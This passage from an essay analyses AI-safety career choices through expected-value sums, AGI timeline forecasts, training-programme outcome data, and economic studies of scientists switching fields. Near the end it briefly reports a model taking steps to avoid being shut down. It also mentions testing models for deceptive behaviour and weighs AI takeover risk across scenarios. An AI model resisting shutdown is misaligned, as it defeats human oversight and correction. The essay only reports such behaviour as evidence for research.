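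Johan accepted that the essay had moved between these two positions. Johan felt clueless about AI safety, and so concluded that it should get no weight in a personal portfolio and that it wouldn't make sense to specialise in it even on behalf of a community. Johan leaned towards work whose effects are easier to trace, such as caring for family or local animals, but conceded that even helping a child who has fallen off a skateboard could have terrible consequences decades later.

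Guillaume, another commenter, suggested a less drastic response. Preventing extinction is clearly good for people alive today and for the next few generations, whatever it does to the distant future. Someone who accepts this can compare safety work with other work that helps soon, such as reducing poverty. They can also build skills or savings and wait until they know more. But if they never learn which projects help, they will have given up years of more useful work. Johan added that recruiting and training researchers can backfire too, for instance by making an unsolvable problem look under control.

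As hedges, savings and general skills give the PhD holder flexibility more than protection. They make it easier to change course later, which is useful only if the PhD holder expects to learn something that would justify the change.

### What a trial can teach

The value of information is how much better a decision should turn out if you learn something before making it. Suppose the PhD could find out which of the four advisers is right about p before choosing a job.

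| p | Better job | Value of the better job | Value of always choosing safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Pandemic research | 1 unit | 0.02 units |
| 1% | Pandemic research | 1 unit | 0.2 units |
| 10% | Safety research | 2 units | 2 units |
| 50% | Safety research | 10 units | 10 units |
| Average | | 3.5 units | 3.06 units |

Knowing p perfectly would raise the expected value of the PhD's career from 3.06 to 3.5 units, about 15%. The gain is this small, even though the advisers disagree by a factor of 500, because the PhD would choose safety research without the information, and that is already the right choice when the stakes are highest. The information helps only if one of the two sceptics is right, and then it adds less than 1 unit.

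Imperfect information is worth much less, and often nothing. The PhD starts by giving the two worried advisers a combined weight of 50%. New evidence would have to cut that weight to about 15% to make pandemic research the better choice. If it cut the weight only to 33%, the PhD would still choose safety research.

A year of work in a safety lab is unlikely to provide such strong evidence. In 2023, eight weeks of discussion with worried experts barely changed the sceptics' estimates. The PhD would spend far longer in the lab, but mostly on one narrow project. The PhD's estimate might rise simply because they spend every day with worried colleagues, many of whom have read the same arguments.

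Information about p would be worth more if other people could use it, though p would be no easier to discover. Perfect knowledge of p saves the PhD about 0.44 units, so seven people in the same position who acted on it would together gain more than the value of one safety career. 80,000 Hours makes a general version of this argument and guesses that a community should put 5–30% of its resources into exploration. In a community of 3,000 people, that would mean 150 to 900 people testing new approaches or researching priorities.

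A trial teaches much more about personal fit. Suppose the PhD is equally likely to be 1.8 times or 0.2 times as productive in safety research as the estimates assumed. After the earlier correction for the optimizer's curse, safety research was worth 1.02 units and pandemic research 0.97. If a trial reveals the PhD's productivity, they can stay in safety when it is worth 1.84 units and leave when it is worth only 0.2. The expected value rises to

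0.5 × 1.84 + 0.5 × 0.97 = 1.40 units,

which is 38% more than choosing safety research without a trial. The trial is so valuable because the two jobs were almost tied. If the PhD trusted the uncorrected figure of 3.06, the same discovery would add only 6%.

The gain also depends on how long the PhD can use what they have learned. Spending the first year on a trial raises the average yearly value by 34% over a ten-year career and by 25% over a three-year one. In both cases it makes sense to start with the job whose fit is more uncertain, since the PhD can switch to the other if it goes badly.

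A person can find some evidence about fit before starting a job. For technical safety research, 80,000 Hours suggests that strong software engineers could apply for practical research jobs straight away, even without machine learning experience. People who could get into a top-ten doctoral programme in machine learning might go on to lead research, and those with a very strong background in mathematics or theoretical computer science would probably suit theoretical work.

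A trial period won't measure fit perfectly. A promising researcher may have a bad supervisor or an unworkable project, and a mediocre researcher may get lucky. Someone trying out research should therefore give less weight to the project's results than to evidence that would carry over to another project, such as how quickly they learned and whether experienced colleagues found their ideas useful. Someone who dislikes doing experiments might still be good at policy, management or communications within the same field.

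### Starting now or building skills

A long trial or a second degree makes less sense if transformative AI is only a few years away. In May 2026, Todd told 80,000 Hours that people should plan for three scenarios. In the first, AI companies automate their own research within a couple of years, and AGI follows around 2030 or slightly earlier. In the second, shortages of computing power and other bottlenecks delay automated research until the early 2030s. In the third, current methods stop working or become too expensive, and progress stalls for perhaps several decades.

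Forecasts in 2026 gave all three scenarios some support. Todd said that forecasters with good records put the chance of AI research being automated that year at about 10%, and that Jack Clark of Anthropic put it at 60% by the end of 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports the eighth wave of the LEAP survey, gives much later dates for AGI. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the expert's median date for that agreement was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters' median date was 2047.

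These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because automating AI research is a narrower goal than AGI as LEAP defined it. Under LEAP's definition, AGI must outperform 90% of professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost.

The panel may also be underestimating how fast AI is improving. Its median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would have 80% reliability on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a model that could already manage tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

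In the next example, the PhD holder can either start safety research now and do 1 unit of good a year, or train for two years and then do 1.5 units a year. Only work done before AGI counts.

| Time until AGI | Probability | Start now | Train first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 30% | 3 units | 1.5 units |
| 8 years | 40% | 8 units | 9 units |
| 20 years | 30% | 20 units | 27 units |
| Expected value | | 10.1 units | 12.2 units |

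Training first is better on average, even though it halves what the PhD achieves if AGI comes early. But a unit of work may do more good in the early scenario, when fewer people are prepared and governments have had little time to respond. If it does four times as much good there as in the middle scenario, and a quarter as much in the late one, then with the same probabilities, starting now is the better choice, worth 8.3 units compared with 7.4 for training first.

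Researchers disagree about how much extra weight the early scenario deserves. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note by MacAskill and Mia Taylor, compares automated AI research arriving by 2027, 2035 and 2045. If it comes early, fewer people will be working on the danger of AI takeover, and the danger will probably be greater. But waiting gives people time to learn more and build up resources. Effective altruism has grown by about 10–25% a year, and at that rate its resources would grow two- to sixfold over eight years.

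The note also estimates that a future without AI takeover would be worth 30–50% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, mainly because a sudden early breakthrough is more likely to leave a few people with extreme power. Reducing takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario might therefore do as much good as reducing it by up to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. Dividing the PhD's extra weight for the early scenario by 1.5 would shrink the advantage of starting now from 12% to 4%. The estimate depends on difficult political judgements, including how much influence China will have later, so it can't settle such a close choice.

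Forethought finds it plausible that well-informed researchers who can start immediately should focus on early scenarios. Funders have more reason to focus on later ones, because it takes time to find good uses for tens of billions of dollars.

Career stage can matter more than any of these weights. A student who would become three times as productive after two years of training should train even if AGI may be only three years away, since one year at triple speed achieves as much as three years at the original speed. A senior researcher who would gain only 10% from the same training should start research now even if AGI is 20 years away. For the same reason, Delaney's *What timelines to act on* suggests that people in important government jobs or at leading AI companies should focus on very early scenarios, while school pupils should focus on later ones, even if they agree on the probabilities.

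Toby Ord's median date for AI that transforms scientific progress is 2038, but Ord told Rob Wiblin in 2026 that it could conceivably happen within nine months. Ord (2026), in *Broad Timelines*, argues that work that takes years to pay off can do enough good if such AI arrives late to make up for the risk of finishing too late. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) calls it a mistake to choose the plan that minimises regret instead of the one that does the most good. A PhD student who abandons useful training only because they would hate to miss the critical moment could be making this mistake.

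### If AI can do the research

Automated research would change the value of the PhD's skills before it made the PhD unemployed. Todd estimates that a company with an AI able to do AI research could run the equivalent of about 10 million researchers. Two years spent learning to do experiments that AI can do by the end of the second year would be largely wasted. According to Qureshi (2026), Todd expects skills to become more valuable if AI can't fully automate them or if they make AI more useful. Engineers who review AI-written code are already busier.

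AI may take over some jobs much later than others. Ord thinks the gap between superintelligence and AI that can do a senior professional's job could be six months to 20 years, depending on the job. Todd says preventing engineered pandemics mainly requires engineers and people who can build companies. If physical testing and manufacturing are slow to automate, a PhD with those skills may still be useful in pandemic work after AI has taken over much of computational safety research.

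Automation might also strengthen the case for earning to give. The 2025 essay argued that once AI can do most intellectual work, money may achieve more than a human researcher's labour, because donors could pay for AI researchers instead. Forethought likewise thinks AI labour could be a very scalable way to spend money on safety if there is enough time to use it while it is still under control. But earning to give could fail if AGI comes before the PhD has saved much, if AI automates the PhD's own well-paid job first, or if there is no safe period in which to hire AI researchers. Money is also useful now. Todd said that METR had about 30 excellent projects and enough staff for only one or two in the next quarter.

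### Advice in 2026

80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce risks from AI* advises people at the start of their careers to spend 20 to 200 hours learning about AI, talking to people in the field and perhaps doing short projects, and then to apply for jobs. Even 200 hours is about five weeks of full-time work, so this tests fit in much less time than another degree would. According to the guide, most people at this stage will need one to three years of building skills before they concentrate on using them, though some can get a junior job or a fellowship straight away. Someone who has just finished a PhD may already have many of the necessary research skills.

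In the interview, Todd recommended applying to many jobs and fellowships, which last from three months to two years, and then reassessing. People who get no offers could spend a year or two learning a useful skill elsewhere, for example in government, a startup or another cause. Todd said that many people had changed careers within months, but that the jobs are very competitive. The successful cases are weak evidence of an average applicant's chances, because people who tried and failed are less likely to be cited as examples.

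The advice used to be less urgent. In Cold Takes' *Jobs that can help with the most important century*, Karnofsky warned against rushing into an AI job that was a mediocre fit, and thought it better to build skills elsewhere and wait for a great one. 80,000 Hours now thinks most of its readers should seriously consider leaving what they are doing to work on AI, but accepts that some will be far better suited to another problem or unconvinced by the arguments about AI.

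The PhD graduate could follow much of this advice without first deciding how likely an AI catastrophe is. They could apply for both kinds of job, ask each employer who else might take the post, and start with a fellowship in the field where their fit is harder to predict. Before starting, they should write down what result would make them leave, because after a year, new friends and specialised training will make it harder to judge the work impartially.

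## How people actually choose careers in this field

The PhD in the running example compares two jobs by putting a probability into a formula. It is hard to find out whether real researchers do anything similar. Surveys record what people say they care about, and training programmes count how many alumni go on to work on AI safety. Neither can show what a person would have done with a different belief or without the training. Economists have tried to answer such questions about scientists, mostly with data from biology.

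### What people say they care about

About 1,850 people answered Rethink Priorities' 2024 survey of the effective altruism movement. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* summarises the results. Around 70% rated AI risks as a top or near-top priority, and about as many said the same of global health and poverty. Biosecurity came next at 62%. Respondents were slightly more likely to pick AI than global health as their single top cause.

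People who accepted longtermism, were neutral about risk and approved of projects with a small chance of a large benefit tended to give AI a higher priority. Support for biosecurity was only weakly related to these views. This is roughly what one would expect from the PhD's two jobs, since pandemic research looks worthwhile under many more assumptions than safety research does. People who thought one should defer to mainstream experts tended to rate AI lower.

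None of this shows whether people accept longtermism and then turn to AI, or take jobs in AI safety and then pick up longtermism from colleagues. Rating a cause highly is also much easier than changing jobs for it. The best predictor of a person's priorities was how involved they were in the movement. Highly engaged respondents would give 38.9% of the movement's resources to causes that concern the long-term future, compared with 35.0% for respondents as a whole.

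In 2024, MATS, which pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors, asked alumni of its first four programmes what they planned to do, how they expected their work to do good, and how they weighed immediate impact against building experience. It published nine of the answers. One person was about to join Anthropic, partly to build skills and savings. Another was considering AI governance because so few people there had technical knowledge. A third had been applying for safety jobs for years and had begun to doubt that getting one would make much difference.

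None of the nine mentions a probability of catastrophe or compares AI with another problem. This is weak evidence about how they chose the field, because MATS picked the answers, asked people to spend less than five minutes on them, and was writing to people who had already tried AI safety. But they mostly mention fit, gaps in the field and the next step in a career.

### How many people work in the field

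*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in September 2025, 600 of them on technical research and 500 on policy, advocacy and other work. The same analyst estimated that 300 people did technical research and 100 did the other work in 2022. The student who compared safety research with donations used the 1,100 figure to work out what one more person would add.

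The count is rough. The analyst found organisations partly with an AI research tool and estimated their staff from their websites. An academic who works on technical safety objected that many people do such work at places that don't describe themselves as AI safety organisations. An employee of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence said the centre's figure of 25 people was too high, because perhaps a quarter of its work is relevant. The technical list also includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40.

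Some of the apparent growth may come from better counting. Organisations that already existed in 2022 account for 294 of the 489 people on the non-technical list. Either their staff has nearly tripled since then, or the earlier estimate of 100 missed many people.

Few of these people work at the largest AI companies. The technical list has 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, roughly estimated that the companies' safety staff might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean at most a few hundred people.

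Growth in headcount is also a net figure. The field could have grown by 700 because 700 people joined and nobody left, or because 1,000 joined and 300 gave up. Someone deciding whether to join would be more interested in the 300 who gave up.

### Where alumni of training programmes end up

BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* compares how many people worked on AI safety before and after being offered a place on an AI alignment course. BlueDot received 450 applications and offered 342 people a place. From their CVs and applications, it judged that 18 of the 342 already worked on AI safety. It later looked all 342 up online and surveyed them in January 2024, and found that 123, or 36%, were working on AI safety roughly full-time.

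Of the 105 people in the increase, 85 had already said in their applications that they wanted to work on AI safety, so the increase does not measure the effect of the course. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plan. BlueDot Impact believes that most of these 20 would not have entered the field without the course, and that the course helped the 85 find good jobs sooner.

If all 20 count, the course changed the careers of about 6% of the people it admitted. At roughly £440 per student, each changed career would have cost about £7,500, which is very cheap. Dividing the same total by 105 would give about £1,400, but that would mean crediting the course with everyone who had already made up their mind.

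The 20 people changed direction, so they are the most interesting cases for studying how beliefs affect careers. But BlueDot doesn't report how likely they thought catastrophe was, before or after the course.

MATS reports much higher rates. In its 2024 survey, 78% of respondents were doing alignment work, including 49% in a job or internship and 29% working independently. But only 72 alumni replied, or 46%. The true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others worked on alignment, to 90%, if all of them did. Alumni with good news are probably more likely to reply, so the true share may well be below 78%.

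In a later survey, from the third quarter of 2025, MATS received 123 responses and analysed 106. It warns that alumni chose whether to take part and that successful ones are overrepresented. The results also contradict each other and need checking before anyone relies on them. The share of alumni working at AI safety organisations is 50–80% or more in the text, but between 83% and 100% for every cohort in the table. The table also shows 94% of the latest cohort at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a frontier lab (a company that builds the most advanced AI), which is possible only if nearly everyone belongs in both categories. In the text, connections and a stronger CV rank above research skills as the main benefit, but in the table research skills come first.

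### What a programme would have to prove

*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) audited 17 programmes that prepare people for careers in AI safety. None had published results for a comparison group, such as rejected applicants. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. Some of the most impressive figures appear in the least detailed documents.

| Programme | How it collected or published the figure | Alumni working in AI safety |
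|---|---|---|
| BlueDot, 2022 course | Online search for everyone offered a place, plus a survey | 36% |
| MATS, first four programmes | Survey with a 46% response rate | 78% |
| Talos Fellowship | Donation appeal | 70% (58 of 83) |
| LASR Labs | Recruitment posts | 90% |

The programmes admit different people, so the table doesn't show which is best. A selective fellowship could have the highest rate and no effect if it admitted only people who would have entered the field anyway. Thomas-Walters points out that 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that determined might well have found another way into the field.

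A programme has added someone to the field only if that person would not have entered it without the programme and the employer would not have hired somebody equally good instead.

For the first condition, Thomas-Walters proposes comparing people who only just got in with people who only just missed. Most programmes give applicants a numerical score and reject the great majority. Close to the cutoff, a small difference in score says little about ability. In one set of ratings, a senior researcher looked back at 60 junior safety researchers and compared how promising they had seemed at first with how promising they seemed later. The average hardly changed, but individual ratings moved by a typical 1.4 points on a ten-point scale. The effect of the programme at the cutoff is then

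share of people just above it who work in AI safety − share of people just below it who do,

measured perhaps 18 months after the decision. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It needs no new survey, because the programmes already have the scores, and public profiles show where most people work. Programmes would need past applicants' consent or another legal basis for using the scores this way.

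Suppose 60% of applicants who just got in work in AI safety 18 months later, compared with 45% of those who just missed. The programme could advertise a placement rate of 60%, but it moved only 15 people in every 100 into the field. If employers would have filled nine of those 15 jobs with someone equally good, the field gained six people. The student's calculation assumed that 30% of a new researcher's work was a real addition. Here the figure would be six out of the 60 people placed, or 10%. A near-miss study that also asked employers who else they would have hired could replace the student's guess with a measurement.

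Such a study would need more people near the cutoff than one programme has. By the usual statistical standards, reliably detecting a difference between 60% and 45% takes about 170 people in each group. MATS offered about 120 places in its summer 2026 round, so several programmes would have to pool their data. Rejected applicants also reapply. About 26% of the roughly 2,200 applicants for that round had applied before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* If some applicants who narrowly missed the cutoff get in a year later, the two groups become more alike, and the comparison will understate the training's effect.

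Ryan Kidd of MATS objected to a commenter's suggestion that the programme choose among its best applicants at random. He said that mentors volunteer their time and choose their own fellows, and that MATS mainly aims to get good people into safety careers faster, rather than to recruit people who would never have entered the field. Thomas-Walters replied that studying past applicants would not affect any mentor, and that researchers can also measure whether people start careers sooner by comparing how long each group takes to find a first job.

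Someone who had run similar courses argued that a programme may exist mainly for its three best participants, who do more than the other 12 combined. Comparing the 15th person admitted with the 16th on the list doesn't show how the programme affected those three, and this problem is harder to fix. Thomas-Walters answered that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. That seems right for getting a first job, but less so for founding an organisation. One alumnus told MATS that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, would not exist without the programme.

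After 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, MATS concluded that organisations are extremely selective because they are short of senior researchers who can supervise juniors. Many people who want to work on AI safety therefore work elsewhere, so their jobs are not evidence of what they believe.

### What it takes to change a scientist's direction

If senior researchers are the scarce group, a funder might try to pay established scientists to switch fields. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimates what this costs in biomedical research. The US National Institutes of Health usually lets scientists propose their own projects, but it sometimes sets aside $2–3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. Myers studied which scientists applied for this money.

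A scientist is more likely to apply for a grant if the topic is close to their previous work and if more money is available. If moving one unit further from past work lowers the chance of applying by σ, and each extra dollar raises it by φ, then σ/φ is the number of dollars needed to offset one unit of distance. The estimate has to account for competition, because scientists know that large grants attract rivals. Otherwise, someone could see scientists passing up large grants and wrongly conclude that they hardly care about money.

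Even with that correction, scientists need a lot of money to change direction. *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers, 2019) estimates that a scientist would have to expect roughly $4 million in funding to change about 30% of what they study, which is much more than the institutes award through any of their common types of grant. *The Economics of Science* (Myers, 2024) puts the elasticity at about 0.1, so 10% more expected funding produces a shift of about 1%. Being in the top percentile for similarity to past work raises the chance of applying about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020).

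Myers derived the price from a model of who applies, but also has more direct causal evidence on the effects of winning. Unrelated budget limits gave some proposals of equal quality different chances of success. Comparing the applicants shows that the winners published more, and on subjects closer to the funder's topic. In the 2019 account, both effects fade after four to five years, but the 2024 lecture describes the changes of direction as persistent. A funder therefore shouldn't count on one grant to keep people in a new field.

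These results probably apply best to a professor with a laboratory, trained staff and a reputation in one subject. Someone with a new PhD has much less to give up. Among the MATS alumni who answered in 2024, 40% had only a bachelor's degree and 20% had a PhD, so the people who moved into AI safety through that route mostly had little to give up. The $4 million is also research funding, not pay, and the biologists were choosing among topics in medicine. A machine-learning researcher who starts testing models for dangerous behaviour may change less than 30% of their work, while a virologist making the same move would change nearly all of it.

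The study is about money, and a scientist who came to believe that AI was likely to kill them might switch fields without being paid to. But if switching is hard, beliefs would also have less effect. In the PhD's example, suppose the difficulty of leaving pandemic research is equivalent to losing 2 units of good. The break-even probability then rises from 5% to 15%, and an adviser's estimate of 10% would no longer be a reason to move.

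Scott Stern asked how much pay scientists give up to do science. This is hard to tell from salaries alone, because the best scientists tend to get both the jobs with the most science and the highest pay. Suppose one biologist could earn $100,000 in a job without research freedom or $90,000 in a job with it, and a more able one could earn $130,000 or $115,000. Each would earn less in the job with freedom. But if only the more able biologist takes that job, she earns $15,000 more than the other, and freedom appears to raise pay.

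*Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 2004) compared several job offers made to the same biologist before they accepted one, and found that the more scientific jobs paid less. People accept less pay for work they enjoy, but research can also make them more valuable to the firm, which may share some of the gain with them. The first effect was evidently larger.

Some MATS alumni said they would have worked without a stipend, but they were answering a hypothetical question after the programme had ended. We also can't infer people's motives from their willingness to accept less pay. A safety researcher may want to prevent a catastrophe, or may simply enjoy the freedom and the colleagues. Safety jobs at large AI companies may involve no sacrifice.

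Scientists' reluctance to move may have benefits. Myers describes a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu in which researchers choose between a technology that people want now and one that might become useful later. They put too little effort into the second because someone else may overtake them before it becomes useful, and they ignore how much their work would help that person. Difficulty switching subjects and differences in belief both counteract this by keeping some people on unfashionable subjects. If every scientist adopted the same estimate of AI risk and could move freely, these people would leave the neglected subjects.

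### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026, about 180 people came to a public talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, discussed objections with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and then took questions. The two later wrote *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which compares the answers of the 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

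They asked a version of the AI researchers' question about extinction and severe disempowerment, and told people to assume that companies would continue largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 40–60% before the talk to 60–80% afterwards, although the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher answer after the talk, and six gave a lower one.

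| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their answer | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The newcomers also became much more confident in their answers, perhaps because they had learned something, or perhaps because they had just spent an hour listening to one side's best speaker before seeing the same questions again. Only two of the ten experts changed their answers, and a group that small can't support any conclusion. All participants rated their own familiarity with the topic.

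The paper doesn't report whether anyone changed their plans. A typical attendee who used the PhD's formula would have had no reason to, because both medians are far above the 5% break-even point. Only someone who started in the lowest category, under 5%, could have crossed it.

There was a much larger difference before Soares began to speak. In the survey, 93% of these people already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. When a student association put the same statement to 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024, about 40% agreed. Two years of AI progress and the age of the audience may explain some of the gap. But most of these people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and that choice probably explains more of the gap than anything Soares said.

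### Why the field's average misleads outsiders

People choose a career in AI safety in much the same way, so the average estimate within the field depends on who joined as well as what they know. Suppose 1,000 scientists consider the PhD's two jobs, and a different 250 agree with each of the four advisers. The average estimate among all 1,000 is 15.3%. The 500 who say 10% or 50% go into safety research, and the 500 who say 0.1% or 1% go into pandemic research.

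A newcomer who surveys both fields will now get an average estimate of 30% from the safety researchers and 0.55% from the pandemic researchers. These averages differ by a factor of 55, even though nobody has exaggerated or learned anything since choosing a field.

The field's average risk estimate also depends on factors unrelated to AI. If pandemic research became three times as valuable, the break-even point would rise to 15%, and only the scientists who put the risk at 50% would choose safety. The field's average would then rise from 30% to 50% without anyone changing their estimate.

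Beliefs about AI risk affect who enters the field and who stays. Worried people are more likely to read about the subject and apply. Programmes may then choose among them partly by what they believe. According to MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, the 2026 application included a score from 0 to 100 for how closely an applicant's ranking of AI risks matched a reference order. MATS wanted to know whether people were applying for the right reasons. Its formula for ranking applicants for experimental research uses only research skills, technical execution and soft skills, so the score may have had little influence there. People who get in but later stop believing in the danger have a reason to leave.

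Self-selection can also lower a group's average risk estimate. Kestin and Soares note that AI researchers chose their careers too, and that someone who thought the technology very dangerous might have avoided building it.

Selection into the field distorts insiders' average view of the risk, but it doesn't make any particular argument wrong. A safety researcher who has watched a model take steps to avoid being shut down has evidence that outsiders can check, whatever drew the researcher to the field. Outsiders learn more from such evidence than from counting how many insiders are worried.

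### Whether beliefs about catastrophe change careers

None of these surveys, programme reports or economic studies links a person's estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe to the career they later chose. They show that people who prioritise AI share certain beliefs, that many people who want to enter the field do so, and that established scientists are expensive to move. These findings are consistent with the estimate having no influence on career choices or determining them entirely.

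To find out how people's estimates affect their choice of career, researchers would have to ask for those estimates before people choose. Programmes could add the question to their application forms, with a fixed definition of catastrophe and a fixed date. They should also ask how much of the danger research could remove, how much the applicant expects to contribute, and what the applicant would do otherwise, since two people with the same estimate can have very different reasons to join. Applicants would need to know that their answers wouldn't affect their chances of being accepted, because otherwise they would say what they think the selectors want to hear.

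The researchers would then follow everyone for a few years, including those who were unsuccessful, and record which jobs each person was offered and which one they took. If a person had only one offer, accepting it reveals little about what they prefer. For people with several offers, Stern's method would show how much pay they gave up to work on safety, and whether those with higher estimates gave up more.

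Such data could test the PhD's formula. If the formula describes how people choose, a change from 2% to 10% should make them switch, because it crosses the break-even point, but a change from 50% to 70% should make no difference. If people instead choose careers out of enthusiasm, the second change might matter as much as the first. If they choose mainly because of job offers, friends and personal fit, neither change will predict much about their choices.

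Even a strong correlation wouldn't prove that the belief came first, because people may raise their estimates after deciding to enter the field. An experiment would have to change the estimates of randomly chosen people. For example, the organisers of an oversubscribed talk could allocate seats by lottery and compare the careers of those who got in with those who did not. But people also meet at talks, and a new contact may lead to a job whatever the listener believes. Giving people something to read avoids that problem, though in Field's survey of AI experts none of the four texts clearly changed anyone's views.

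The experiment would also have to be large, because few people change direction. By BlueDot's figures, about 6% of those admitted to its course did. If half as many would have changed direction without the course, detecting the difference would take about 750 people in each group. The Harvard survey had 89 respondents and was anonymous, so nobody can look up what they did next.
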